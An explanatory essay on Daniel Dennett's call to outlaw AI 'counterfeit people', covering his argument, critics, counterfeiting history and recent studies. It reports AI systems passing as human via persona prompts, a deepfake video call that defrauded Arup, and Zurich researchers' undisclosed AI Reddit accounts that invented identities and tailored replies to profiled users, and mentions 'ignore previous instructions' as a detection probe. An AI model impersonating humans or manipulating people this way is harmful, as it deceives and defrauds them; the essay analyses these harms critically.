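# Daniel Dennett's "Counterfeit People": The Case for Outlawing AI That Passes as Human

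## What did Dennett argue, and where did the idea come from?

Daniel Dennett was a philosopher at Tufts University who spent his career trying to explain consciousness in scientific terms, most famously in his 1991 bestseller *Consciousness Explained*. He died in April 2024. In Gus Carter's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), he was still warning that AI could end human civilisation.

He had set out that warning a year earlier in a short essay for The Atlantic, *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (May 2023). "Counterfeit people" is his name for AI systems that can pass for real human beings in digital settings, for example as a voice on the phone or an account that joins a political argument. He called them the most dangerous artifacts in human history. He wanted the law to punish anyone who makes them and anyone who passes them along, even if someone else made them.

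### The argument

Dennett argues that counterfeiting money has been a serious crime for as long as money has existed because it undermines the trust on which society depends. AI now lets anyone create fake people who pass for real in many of the places where we meet online. In Dennett's view, making fake people deserves even harsher punishment than making fake money, because fake people threaten human freedom as well as the economy.

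Dennett blames the deception partly on the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge converses with one or two hidden parties and must identify the machine. Turing meant the game as a benchmark for thought, but a machine passes by fooling the judge. Dennett argues that the test made deception a goal for engineers, and that a richly funded industry now pursues it.

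The other part of the explanation is a human habit, which Dennett describes with a concept from his own philosophy, the intentional stance. To take this stance towards a thing is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People do this without noticing when they play chess against a phone. They cannot follow the program's calculations, but they can guess its next move quite well by supposing that it wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen. The habit is harmless with a chess program, but Dennett argues that we take the same stance towards anything that talks sensibly to us, that a designer can easily trigger it, and that even experts can hardly resist it.

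Dennett argued that learning to detect counterfeit people would itself be harmful. Even if we teach one another reliable ways to expose them, we will have to use those methods on our friends, which will do enormous damage to trust. He had put this more sharply in an essay for Wired, *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), where he called the capacity to withhold personhood from an apparent person "an ugly talent", reeking of racism.

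Dennett expects the richest and most powerful people, companies and governments to control the systems that hold our attention, and to use them for their own ends. Counterfeit people may either play on our fears to talk us into policies and convictions that leave us open to more manipulation, or wear us out until we stop trying to sort true from false, pay no attention at all and become passive. Dennett thinks either outcome would be fatal to democracy, because he sees democracy as dependent on the informed consent of the governed.

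The last step in his argument concerns control of the systems themselves. Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce. Dennett, who wrote about Darwin for much of his life, points out that evolution can happen without living organisms, as long as there are copies that differ from one another and some spread better than others. If we mostly copy the programs that charm us best, programs will get better at charming us without anyone planning it.

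John Danaher, a legal scholar, analysed this reasoning in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He noticed that Dennett moves from the loss of trust, which is the harm in the money case, to the loss of freedom and then to the collapse of civilisation. Danaher therefore sets aside the money comparison and restates the core argument as a syllogism: the state should outlaw anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom and severely punish those responsible; counterfeit people carry that risk; so the state should outlaw them and punish their makers.

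That reconstruction is fair, but its first premise is too strong as it stands. Many things put democracy at some risk, including partisan television, yet few people want to imprison its producers. So the conclusion holds only if the risk is very large. The size of the risk is a factual question, on which Dennett offers a forecast rather than evidence.

The premise that democracy requires informed consent has critics too. Danaher mentions that it might be rejected by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who published a long reply to Dennett, *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), within a month of the essay. Voters have always been ignorant of a great deal, and democracies have run on their consent anyway. This is a reason to doubt that consent must be informed, but it does much less to answer the fear that a hidden party could manufacture the consent, which is the part of Dennett's worry that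 AI makes new.

### The remedies, and two ways to read the ban

Dennett first asks that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. To enforce this, he proposes a watermark, a pattern built into AI output so that devices can recognise it. His model is the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that stops copiers and scanners from copying them. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts a fake message with a warning. Anyone who disables a watermark, or passes along material that has lost its watermark, would face "horrific penalties". AI companies would be strictly liable for any misuse of their products and of whatever those products produce. This means they would be legally responsible for harm without proof of negligence or bad intent. Dennett opposed the death penalty, but he wanted executives and their technicians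 to risk life in prison.

It is unclear whether Dennett wants to ban all humanlike AI or only humanlike AI that hides what it is.

Several of his sentences suggest that he wanted the wider ban. He writes that we must outlaw "the creation of counterfeit people", and he makes no exception there for labeled ones. He also compares the systems with nuclear bombs, which a label would not make safe. Danaher, too, describes the essay as a call for a total ban.

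Other sentences fit only the narrower ban. Dennett defines his target as people who "can pass for real", which excludes a chatbot that says it is a chatbot. The watermark passage is stronger evidence. He wants patterns that "scream FAKE!" on our screens, which would be unnecessary if the law had removed the systems that produce the fakes. When the philosophy news site Daily Nous summarised the essay in *Dennett on AI*, one commenter read the proposal as a ban on AIs that pose as humans, which is a separate question from whether an AI has real beliefs. Two readers of Andy Masley's blog later had much the same dispute. One argued that an AI that acknowledges being an AI is therefore not counterfeit. The other agreed, if Dennett meant only transparency, but thought his severe language implied much more.

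The narrower and wider bans would treat some companion apps differently. One such app might have a name, a warm voice and a memory of everything its user has confided, but state at the top of the screen that it is an AI. The narrower ban would allow it, while the wider one would make its designers criminals. The narrower ban is the better reading of the essay, since nearly all the measures Dennett proposes are ways of labelling AI. But it fits poorly with half of his argument. A label restores trust between strangers online, but it is much less clear that it stops a company from steering people who know they are talking to a machine.

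### Where the idea came from

In a Wired piece published four years before the Atlantic essay, Dennett objected to humanlike design itself, even when users were told they were dealing with a machine. The piece, adapted from his chapter in the anthology *Possible Minds*, begins with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1950 that machines "helpless by themselves" might allow some human beings to increase their control over the rest. It thus already connects counterfeit people to political power. Dennett's slogan was that we are making tools, not colleagues, and he thought the chief danger of the AI of the day was that people would mistake it for AI that could think. He argued that Turing's test had lured the field into a trap, and that developers had since added "cutesy humanoid touches" to disarm the uninitiated. He cited ELIZA, the early chatbot whose users believed they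 were having a heart-to-heart talk with it, to the dismay of its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, and the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on a restricted Turing test, where simple tricks regularly fooled intelligent people. He called such embellishments "false advertising" and wrote that they deserved condemnation rather than applause.

In 2019 Dennett wanted to license and bond the operators of powerful AI systems, as we license pharmacists and crane operators. He expected insurers to press manufacturers to search for flaws in their systems and admit them, and manufacturers who "overlooked" flaws would face heavy penalties. Candidates for a licence would take a kind of inverted Turing test that tests the judge, who must find the gaps in a system before being allowed to operate it.

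In the same essay, Dennett explains why he does not count machines among the beings who can make promises. He had challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought this was difficult because a program with a backup copy has little to lose from prison or dismantling, so no penalty would hold it to its word.

In the Wired essay, Dennett worried that people would trust a machine's advice too much. By 2023 his concern had shifted slightly, and he feared that people would lose trust in each other. The Wired essay also doesn't include the comparison with counterfeit money or the call to imprison people who make AI systems.

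Others had already used the word "counterfeit" in print. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, was proposing new laws of robotics by May 2019, when The Jakarta Post covered them in *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019). The most controversial was a rule against humanoid robots and AI. His example was Duplex, a Google assistant that phoned people about reservations without telling them they were talking to a computer. In his 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics*, the rule is that robotic systems and AI "should not counterfeit humanity". Pasquale asks whether we want to live in a world where people do not know if they are dealing with a fellow human or a machine, and he objects that whole subfields of AI work at making the two harder to tell apart. He also argues that hospitals, schools and police stations have little to gain from software in humanoid bodies. The excerpt published by Brooklyn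 Law School does not spell out a parallel with money, though the verb suggests one. Pasquale's rule has the same two sides as Dennett's ban, since he cites the growing consensus for disclosure and then argues against humanoid machines in general.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on Dennett's writings, with his permission. The resulting model is nicknamed DigiDan. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers per question from the model without picking the best ones. Participants then saw the five answers to each question side by side and tried to identify Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

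The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did nearly as well, at 48%, and the 98 ordinary participants were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The model was not copying Dennett's text. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, reports that a plagiarism checker found only 5% overlap between the model's answers and a body of text that included the training material. The experiment measured how well a machine can imitate one man's short written replies. It was not a Turing test, as Eric Schwitzgebel himself stressed, because nobody could question the model or follow up on a weak answer.

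Danaher conjectures, based on Dennett's memoir *I've Been Thinking*, that this experience contributed to Dennett's unease. Some evidence from the time supports him. Dennett told Vice, for *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, that he would sign on to a few of the machine's best answers "without further ado". He also saw "very dangerous prospects" in the technology's near future and thought legislation should outlaw some of its uses, which goes further than licensing. But he had been complaining about machines disguised as humans for three years before DigiDan was built, so it can at most have strengthened his concern.

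The vocabulary of the Atlantic essay developed around the same time. Strasser credits Dennett's 2022 podcast interview with The Economist for the idea that presenting a model's output as the views of an existing person is counterfeiting. In her own paper, posted in March 2023, two months before Dennett's essay, she compares fake people to counterfeit money. She argues that the law should forbid presenting a conversational AI without making clear that it is one, and that both the creators and the users of a counterfeit are guilty of a crime. Those few paragraphs of her paper contain most of Dennett's proposal. Her main examples, however, are replicas of particular people, such as a chatbot built from a dead friend's messages, while Dennett also objects to fakes that resemble no one in particular.

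Dennett's immediate prompt was an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, published in The Economist in April 2023. Harari argued that democracy is a conversation and that machines that master language can wreck it. He wrote that we gain nothing by arguing with a bot, because it has no opinions to change, while it can keep refining its message until it changes ours. It can also fake intimacy, which he considered the most effective weapon in politics. The first regulation he asked for was to require AI to disclose that it is AI. He ended by stating that a human had generated the text, and then asked, "Or has it?" Dennett quoted those closing lines and repeated the demand for disclosure. Schliesser said that Dennett's Atlantic essay amplified Harari's concerns, and found this surprising because Dennett's work had not been known for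 criticizing corporate power and many AI researchers admired him.

Dennett added the comparison with money and the criminal penalties. By July 2023 Harari had adopted both, using the fake-money comparison and calling for prison terms, as Steve Mollman reported in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots* (2023). In a passage from his 2024 book *Nexus*, reproduced on Goodreads, Harari credits Dennett with proposing that governments outlaw fake humans as decisively as they once outlawed fake money.

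## Does the comparison with counterfeit money hold?

Suppose that a share q of the items in circulation is fake, that accepting a fake causes a loss L, and that checking an item before accepting it takes effort c, measured in the same units as L. A perfectly reliable check prevents an average loss of q × L, so checking is worthwhile only when q × L exceeds c.

*Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025), a paper for the US Federal Reserve, estimates that one or two of every 100,000 $20 notes in the country are fake. At the higher figure, a shopkeeper who never checks loses an average of four hundredths of a cent per note. If a check takes two seconds and the shopkeeper's time is worth $20 an hour, each check costs about one cent, more than twenty times what it saves. The result is similar for euro notes, as the Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases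 drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB* put the fakes detected in 2025 at 14 per million genuine notes.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that one online contact in 100 is a fake that will take $5,000 from anyone who trusts it. Trusting every contact then costs an average of $50 each. Half an hour spent verifying a contact costs $10 at the same wage, so checking is worthwhile unless fakes are rarer than one in 500. This assumes the check catches every fake. If it catches only one in five, it saves an average of $10 per contact, which just covers its cost.

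The comparison holds in an important way. Money is useful partly because people can take it without thinking, and Dennett fears that people will lose this convenience in conversation. Roger Ferguson, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in CU Times' *Funny Money Dropping Worldwide* (2003) that a secure currency spares businesses and the public the time and expense of validating it. In Canada, where nine notes in a million were counterfeit in 2024, about 95% of survey respondents said they were confident their notes were genuine, according to CCentral's *Counterfeit currency indicates national trend*.

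Checking whether someone is human takes time and can also offend them. Even with cash, some American shops that can detect fake notes choose not to confront the customer because, as Judson explains, a fight in the shop would cost them more than the note. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who had mocked the Atlantic essay on Twitter, recalls in Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024) that Dennett repeatedly speculated that Sartwell was a chatbot, which Sartwell took as an insult.

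The calculation is different in politics. The last holder of a fake note bears the whole loss, but a reader who believes a fake account in an argument about taxes loses almost nothing personally. L is then close to zero, so checking isn't worth the effort however many of the accounts are fake. The damage falls on everyone, through the votes of people who had no reason to check. Dennett predicted both that people would grow suspicious of their friends and that they would give up sorting true from false. Both could happen, although they seem opposed. People could be suspicious where a mistake would hurt them personally and indifferent where everyone shares the harm.

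Fake people could also spread further than fake money. Judson reports that the few economic models of counterfeiting have only two long-run outcomes, very little counterfeiting or a great deal. In one model, the outcome depends on how much a note costs to produce and how much it is worth. Good fake notes are expensive because a forger needs presses, inks and high-quality paper. The forger must then spread the notes ever more widely, because anyone fooled once becomes wary of the source. Software that imitates a person costs little to copy and can approach thousands of strangers at once. If the models carry over to people, which is very uncertain, trust will be harder to maintain online than in cash transactions.

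Dennett had worked out a deeper version of this comparison long before he wrote about AI fakes. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), he drew on the philosopher Paul Grice to argue that communication works only if the audience has good grounds for trusting the speaker. A liar succeeds only where most people tell the truth, much as a forger succeeds only where most money is real.

### Whom did counterfeiters harm?

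In the Atlantic essay, Dennett explains the old death penalties for counterfeiting by the need to protect trust. Schliesser doubts this history. He thinks counterfeiting mainly harmed the sovereign, who paid salaries and insisted on collecting taxes in the same currency, and who lost an important source of power when others could make it. In his view, the harm to society was less obvious, and in many eras fake money even helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. He adds that the death penalty for counterfeiting disappeared, and lesser penalties became lighter, as sovereignty shifted to parliaments and the people from the start of the nineteenth century.

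Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, pointed out that "counterfeiting" covers two acts. One is passing off base metal as gold, which destroys confidence in coins. The other is striking coins from the proper metal outside the king's mint. Such a coin is as good as any other to the person who accepts it, but the king loses his cut for running the mint. Rulers punished both acts harshly, so a harsh penalty alone doesn't show that the crime threatened trust in coins.

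The historical record gives Schliesser less support than he needs. In *Casualties of Credit*, a study of English finance from 1620 to 1720, the historian Carl Wennerlind (2012) argues that violence was essential to protecting trust in the new culture of credit, and that John Locke and Isaac Newton took prominent parts in the debates about executing monetary criminals. This supports Dennett. The executions also continued after the rise of Parliament, which had gained the upper hand over the crown by 1689. In 1732 it passed the *Broad Coin Act*, which made counterfeiting certain gold coins high treason, punishable by death. Zweig, in *Should Crimes of Capital Get Capital Punishment?*, cites Wennerlind's finding that courts convicted 618 people of counterfeiting British paper currency between 1792 and 1829, and that most of them were hanged. As late as 1827, a court sentenced two coiners to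 death for high treason, according to the Royal Mint Museum's *Counterfeits and Cautionary Tales*.

The order in which Parliament abolished the death penalty for different kinds of forgery is also a problem for Schliesser. Parliament abolished it for most forgery in 1832, the same year it widened the vote, which fits his account. But it kept the penalty for forging wills and certain powers of attorney, as WordDisk's *Forgery, Abolition of Punishment of Death Act 1832* notes, and repealed it only with the *Forgery Act, 1837*. A forged will harms private people, not the sovereign, by attributing words to someone who can't deny them. This is closer to what a counterfeit person does than counterfeiting a coin is, so Dennett might have done better to compare AI fakes with forged signatures.

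Why the penalties fell is a separate question from why they existed. Handler's article *Forgery and the end of the 'bloody code' in early nineteenth-century England* credits their fall to penal reformers, who exploited contemporary scandals to argue that the law had lost touch. Some of those scandals involved forgery. History Today's *Satan's 19th-Century Bank Note* describes how forged notes and coins reached record numbers in 1817, and how the Bank of England's determination to punish the culprits caused a public outcry.

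Those record numbers matter for Dennett's remedy because forgers risked hanging at the time. Sweden's Riksbank also recounts, in *1759*, that people frequently counterfeited its notes even though the notes carried a warning that counterfeiters would hang. By contrast, Judson finds that the estimated share of fake dollars has fallen from about one note in 10,000 in 2005 to about one in 80,000, and partly credits better security features and public education about them. Nobody can say how much forgery there would have been without the death penalty, but the record supports Dennett's proposal to mark fakes more than his proposal to frighten their makers.

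English law on passing fakes was also narrower than a simple ban on "passing along" would be. The 1732 Act offered a £40 reward for catching people who passed counterfeit coins "knowing them to be so forged", and the 1837 Act describes the old forgery offence in similar terms. Most people who forward a message from a counterfeit person will not know they are doing so, and a law modelled on the one against bad money would not punish them.

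Danaher uses Worstall's distinction differently. If sovereigns punished counterfeiters because they were losing power, people who fear counterfeit people may be losing something too. He cites three studies of different kinds of work in which generative AI helped less skilled workers most, and notes that a couple of studies found little benefit for the highly skilled. AI may therefore be eroding the advantage of a "cognitive elite" of highly educated people, in which he includes himself. Talk of counterfeit people might then distract from this loss of status by moving the argument to the more exciting topic of personhood.

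He acknowledges that the studies were early and covered limited tasks, so the levelling effect may not last, and that more capable AI might eventually replace workers of every kind. Even if less skilled workers gain a little, he adds, the companies that own the systems probably gain far more. The elite may also fight back, as the strikes in the entertainment industry suggested. He concedes that his conjecture about motives does not answer Dennett's fears of manipulation, although he doubts that the threat comes mainly from AI's humanlike qualities.

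The last concession matters most because an argument can be sound whatever its author's motives. The conjecture also fits Dennett poorly. A program that helps a junior employee write better reports may well threaten a professor's status, but it doesn't pose as a person, and Dennett didn't object to AI used as a tool.

### Did Dennett contradict himself?

Another objection comes from Dennett's own philosophy of mind. The columnist Tim Sommers, among others, asked what makes a system fake if treating it as having beliefs is what makes it a believer. Dennett had invited the question in 1976, when he called a chess computer an intentional system, his term for anything on which the intentional stance works, and said it didn't have to "really and truly" have beliefs to qualify. One commenter at Daily Nous imagined a reader of Dennett's books replying that it is useful to treat counterfeit people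 as real, and thought Dennett had left himself little principled basis for an answer.

The Noetic Engines blog post *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* makes the same point using Dennett's attack on philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that match a conscious human in every observable way but have no consciousness. Dennett thought the idea absurd because he held that consciousness is nothing beyond what such a being would already have. Given both his zombie argument and his Atlantic essay, Anthropic's language model Claude 2 answered that the argument refuted the essay, because calling an AI counterfeit when it behaves exactly as a human does assumes, as belief in zombies does, that the inner life is missing.

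A counterfeit person only has to behave exactly as a human does for the length of a phone call. A commenter on Masley's blog compared it to the trick answering-machine greetings in old comedies, which fool callers until they try to have a conversation. Most counterfeit money works the same way. By Judson's account, nearly 90% of fake American notes of $20 and below are crude and succeed only because nobody looks closely. Dennett can consistently call a ten-minute imitation a fake, because his argument against zombies concerns a perfect match over a lifetime of behaviour.

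David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave a different defence in the discussion at Daily Nous. He argued that being an intentional system is a matter of degree: humans are thoroughly intentional, thermostats hardly at all, and chatbots a little. Dennett's account of pain and consciousness also depends on what happens inside the brain, so two systems could be equally easy to predict from their beliefs and desires even if only one was conscious. The thread's last commenter said more bluntly that Dennett never equated "person" with "intentional system", and that he was worried about counterfeit people.

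Part of this defence is weaker now. Wallace wrote in 2023 that treating ChatGPT as a believer was helpful but "gives out pretty quickly", and Danaher likewise argued that the method breaks down for current systems in some contexts, though he expected that this might change. An AI agent that works through a long programming job, revising its plan as tests fail, is hard to predict without treating it as a believer. The distinction between intentional systems and persons is stronger, because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Danaher makes it too, and adds that one of Dennett's fears would remain even if AI systems were fully equal to humans, since powerful people could command armies of them more easily than armies of humans. That is true, but this fear doesn't depend on the AI systems being counterfeit.

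Noetic Engines concludes, after correspondence with Dennett, that he allowed for conscious beings that are not persons. Dennett replied to the charge in an email, saying that language models lack higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. That answer goes back to his 1976 paper.

### Would an AI agent count as a person?

In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett lists six conditions that a being must meet to be a person in the moral sense, someone with rights and responsibilities. The first three are that the being is rational, that we ascribe mental states to it, and that others take a certain attitude towards it. Together they define intentional systems, a class so broad that Dennett includes a potted ivy growing towards the light. Any current AI agent also meets these three conditions.

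The fourth condition is reciprocity, which means that a person must be able to take the same attitude towards others, and so have beliefs about beliefs. Dennett looked for evidence in deception, because a creature that plants a false belief seems to be reasoning about another mind. He discusses a dog that scratched at the door until its owner got up to open it, then ran back and took the owner's chair. The dog may simply have learned that scratching makes people stand up, which requires no theory of its owner's mind. One could say the same of an AI agent that drafts a negotiating email around what the other side wants and believes, since training rewarded it for emails that work. But Dennett insisted that even a bird that feigns a broken wing by instinct, to lure a predator from its nest, has beliefs and desires about other minds as much as any human does, provided we are willing to explain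 its behaviour in those terms at all. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's training can hardly disqualify it from meeting the condition.

The fifth condition is verbal communication in Grice's sense. A speaker must intend to produce a response in the audience, intend the audience to recognise that intention, and intend the recognition to be part of the reason for the response. Dennett denied that programmers of the time communicated with computers in this sense, because a program written in Fortran works whether or not the machine understands what the programmer wanted. He left open that later machines might differ, and they do. People now give AI agents vague and misspelled instructions and rely on them to work out what was meant. Whether an agent means anything by its replies is harder to settle, but Dennett can't require it to have Grice's intentions consciously, because he thought that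 human speakers rarely do.

That leaves the sixth condition, a special kind of self-consciousness. Dennett took it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons have second-order volitions: they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them. A smoker who wants the desire to quit to win has a second-order volition. Someone who wants to feel a craving for heroin just to know what it is like doesn't have one if they don't also want to act on the craving. Dennett adds that acting on a second-order volition means using arguments, threats and bribes on oneself, as one would on another person, and that this requires a conscious dialogue with oneself.

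A current agent most plausibly fails here. It can write that it wishes it were less eager to please, but it learned from human writing full of such sentences, so the sentence alone is weak evidence of the wish. More importantly, its developer's training sets most of its inclinations, and it usually can't argue itself into new ones that last beyond the conversation. Letting it retrain itself wouldn't obviously help, because Dennett requires the change to come through the being's own reasoning, which excludes a being that could change its desires only by something like taking a pill. An agent that keeps notes on how it ought to behave and later follows them comes closer, and it is unclear why that could never count.

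So Dennett relied on the right condition in his email, but engineers might satisfy it. His 1976 paper also makes the law harder to draft, because he argued there that personhood is an ideal that humans themselves only approximate, and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. A central bank can say definitely whether a note is genuine, but if nobody can say definitely what a person is, prosecutors would struggle to prove that something is a counterfeit one. Sartwell raised this problem in practical terms when he asked whether Dennett's ban covered Siri, a Roomba or characters in video games, and he got no definition.

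### What makes a copy counterfeit?

A banknote is counterfeit because of who made it. If a forger copied a $20 note so well that no laboratory could tell the difference, the copy would still be counterfeit. This seems to let Dennett argue, without a theory of personhood, that an AI is a fake person because a company built it, however well it behaves.

Dennett had ruled that answer out decades earlier. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994), he attacked the idea that nothing manufactured could be conscious. He called it "origin chauvinism" to think that a thing's history alone gives it some mysterious extra value. He wrote that a perfect imitation of wine from Chateau Plonque, which he invented for the example, is "exactly as good a wine as the real thing, counterfeit though it is". Likewise, an atom-for-atom duplicate of a human being, which he called an "artifactual counterfeit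 of you", might have no claim to your belongings, but it would be as genuine a person as anyone. In 1976 he had written that "one's dignity does not depend on one's parentage", or even on having been born.

Dennett did accept that courts may treat things differently because of their origin, when the purpose is to protect rights that grew out of history. A central bank's exclusive right to issue notes is one such right. But nobody has an exclusive right to issue people, so the maker of an AI doesn't infringe one. The right that matters must belong to the people who deal with the AI. Just as someone who buys Chateau Plonque is entitled to wine from Chateau Plonque, even if the imitation tastes the same, someone who confides in a stranger is entitled to know whether the stranger is human.

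On this reading, an AI becomes a counterfeit person when someone passes it off as human, so Dennett can consistently object to the false label while accepting that a machine might one day be a person. Even an AI that met all six conditions for personhood could be passed off as human. But the comparison with wine supports a narrower law than the comparison with banknotes. Forging money is a crime even before anyone spends it, while a vintner may make as much imitation Plonque as he likes if he labels it honestly.

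## Do AI systems now pass as people, and how much of the harm comes from the disguise?

AI systems can now pass as people in short written conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had an interrogator text a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time, on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. After five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was the person. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as the interrogator and the hidden person.

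In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a fifteen-minute version with 205 online participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
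| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The persona was an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across both groups, it raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, which means interrogators usually judged the machine, not the real person, to be the human. This can happen because interrogators can only compare each party with their own idea of how a human writes, and a machine can fit that idea better than a particular human does. Jones and Bergen add that the humans might have done as well if someone had also told them to act like a 19-year-old who uses slang.

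Neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who would be fooled. Most interrogators made small talk. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the models had learned from so much human writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. A party who didn't know something was also more likely to be human. Experts and people who had practised with feedback might do better, but the study tested neither group.

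The interrogators knew that one of the two parties was a machine, and they could question both. Someone who gets a message from a stranger has no such warning and no second party for comparison, so a machine can probably pass more easily in ordinary life. Passing may be harder over weeks of conversation, because the machine has more chances to make a mistake. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more.

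The persona's effect bears on whether to ban all humanlike AI or only AI that hides what it is. Without the persona, the models mostly failed to convince the interrogator that they were human, even though the researchers had told them to. Somebody had to design the disguise, which favours the narrower ban because there is a person the law can blame. But the disguise took only a written instruction, and Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that such instructions are relatively easy to write.

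### Passing on a video call

On 1 October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced Griffin, a model that generates a talking person in live video. Tavus describes Griffin as the first model to pass a real-time video Turing test, because it found that 48% of the people who spoke to the model for a minute thought they had spoken to a human.

DeepTech深科技's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026) reports that Tavus, when testing its Griffin system, told recruits only that they would spend a minute talking to another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. The last item on a questionnaire then asked whether they had thought the other party might not be real. Of the 54 people who spoke to Griffin, 26 took it for a human, compared with one of 41 for Tavus's previous system.

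With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 61%. Even the lower figure is far above the older system's score, so the improvement is real. It is less clear whether Griffin passed, because Tavus had no comparison group who unknowingly spoke to a real person. A score of 50% means the machine is indistinguishable from a human in Jones and Bergen's test, where the interrogator must choose between the two. But Tavus's participants would presumably have judged a real human to be real far more than half the time, though perhaps not always, because the final question might make people doubt. Griffin probably fell well short of the rate a real human would have achieved.

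Most of those who caught Griffin became suspicious within 20 seconds, perhaps partly because it responds slowly. On a video conversation benchmark built by the chipmaker Nvidia, Griffin typically took 1.9 seconds to respond, while humans took about 0.9. Its overall score for generating conversation was still close to the human score, at 3.83 out of 5 compared with 3.92. Even if some people catch it, a fraudster who can call thousands may still fool others.

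Tavus has released Griffin only as a preview, to a small group of testers. According to DeepTech深科技, the company is holding back a wider release until it finishes a disclosure feature, because the qualities that make Griffin natural to talk to could easily make people believe it is human. Customers use the company's existing avatars for job interviews, sales, training and customer service, none of which requires people to mistake the avatar for a human.

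The announcement drew more than 13 million views on X and raised fears of scams targeting old people, according to Lyon's *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears* (2026). Six days after the launch, the neuroscientist Anil Seth revived Dennett's argument in *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), published in Nautilus. He quotes Dennett's paragraph on democracy in full and argues that nobody should be allowed to create fake people and release them into the world. Seth accepts that some humanlike behaviour may be hard to avoid in AI, and may sometimes help, but he can't think of any legitimate use for an avatar that people cannot tell from a real person.

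Dennett first worried about this nearly a decade earlier, when he heard a company's pitch at a conference in New York. The company wanted to record interviews with Holocaust survivors so that German schoolchildren could ask them questions after the survivors had died. Then it proposed having AI invent answers to questions the survivors had never been asked. By the end of the pitch, it was suggesting replicas of dead parents and children.

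Only some of the harm in Seth's examples depends on deception. An old man loses his savings to a fake caller because he is deceived. A mother who talks to a replica of her dead daughter knows that her daughter is dead. Seth fears that she will never finish grieving, and that fear would apply even if a label on the screen identified the replica as AI throughout.

### What does the disguise add?

Jones and Bergen cite Dennett's essay and argue that the worst harms from language models are likely to occur where people don't know they are dealing with one. Sommers doubts that fake people matter so much, because fraud and manipulation are older than AI and don't require fake people. Alex SL, a commenter on Schliesser's post, makes the same objection, noting that human fraudsters already talk lonely people on dating apps out of their money and human broadcasters already lie about politics. Alex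 SL thinks AI only makes fraud "slightly more efficient", and that people with good judgement won't fall for it.

Impersonation fraud was a large business before AI could do much of the work. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024. That figure covers impostors of every kind, so it shows how lucrative impersonation is but not how much AI has added to the losses.

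"Slightly" is still probably too weak. A program can court thousands of lonely people at once, far more than a human fraudster can. AI can also defeat checks that used to work. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup was rightly suspicious of an email asking for a secret payment. But a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues reassured the employee, who then sent about $25 million to the fraudsters.

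In a case like this, almost all of the harm comes from the disguise, because nobody would send $25 million to a caller who admitted to being an AI imitation of the finance chief. So Dennett is right that the deception is the problem here, even though this kind of fraud existed before AI.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed to be people such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the team first used a model to guess the other user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, so that it could tailor the reply to them.

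In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that no user had said they suspected an AI was writing the AI comments. The forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment and that the invented identities were manipulative. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

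The experiment shows that undisclosed AI can keep posting for months among people who argue for fun. It doesn't show that the disguise made the comments persuasive, because no accounts posted similar comments labeled as AI. The comparison with humans is also loose, because the human comments came from whoever had chosen to reply on the forum.

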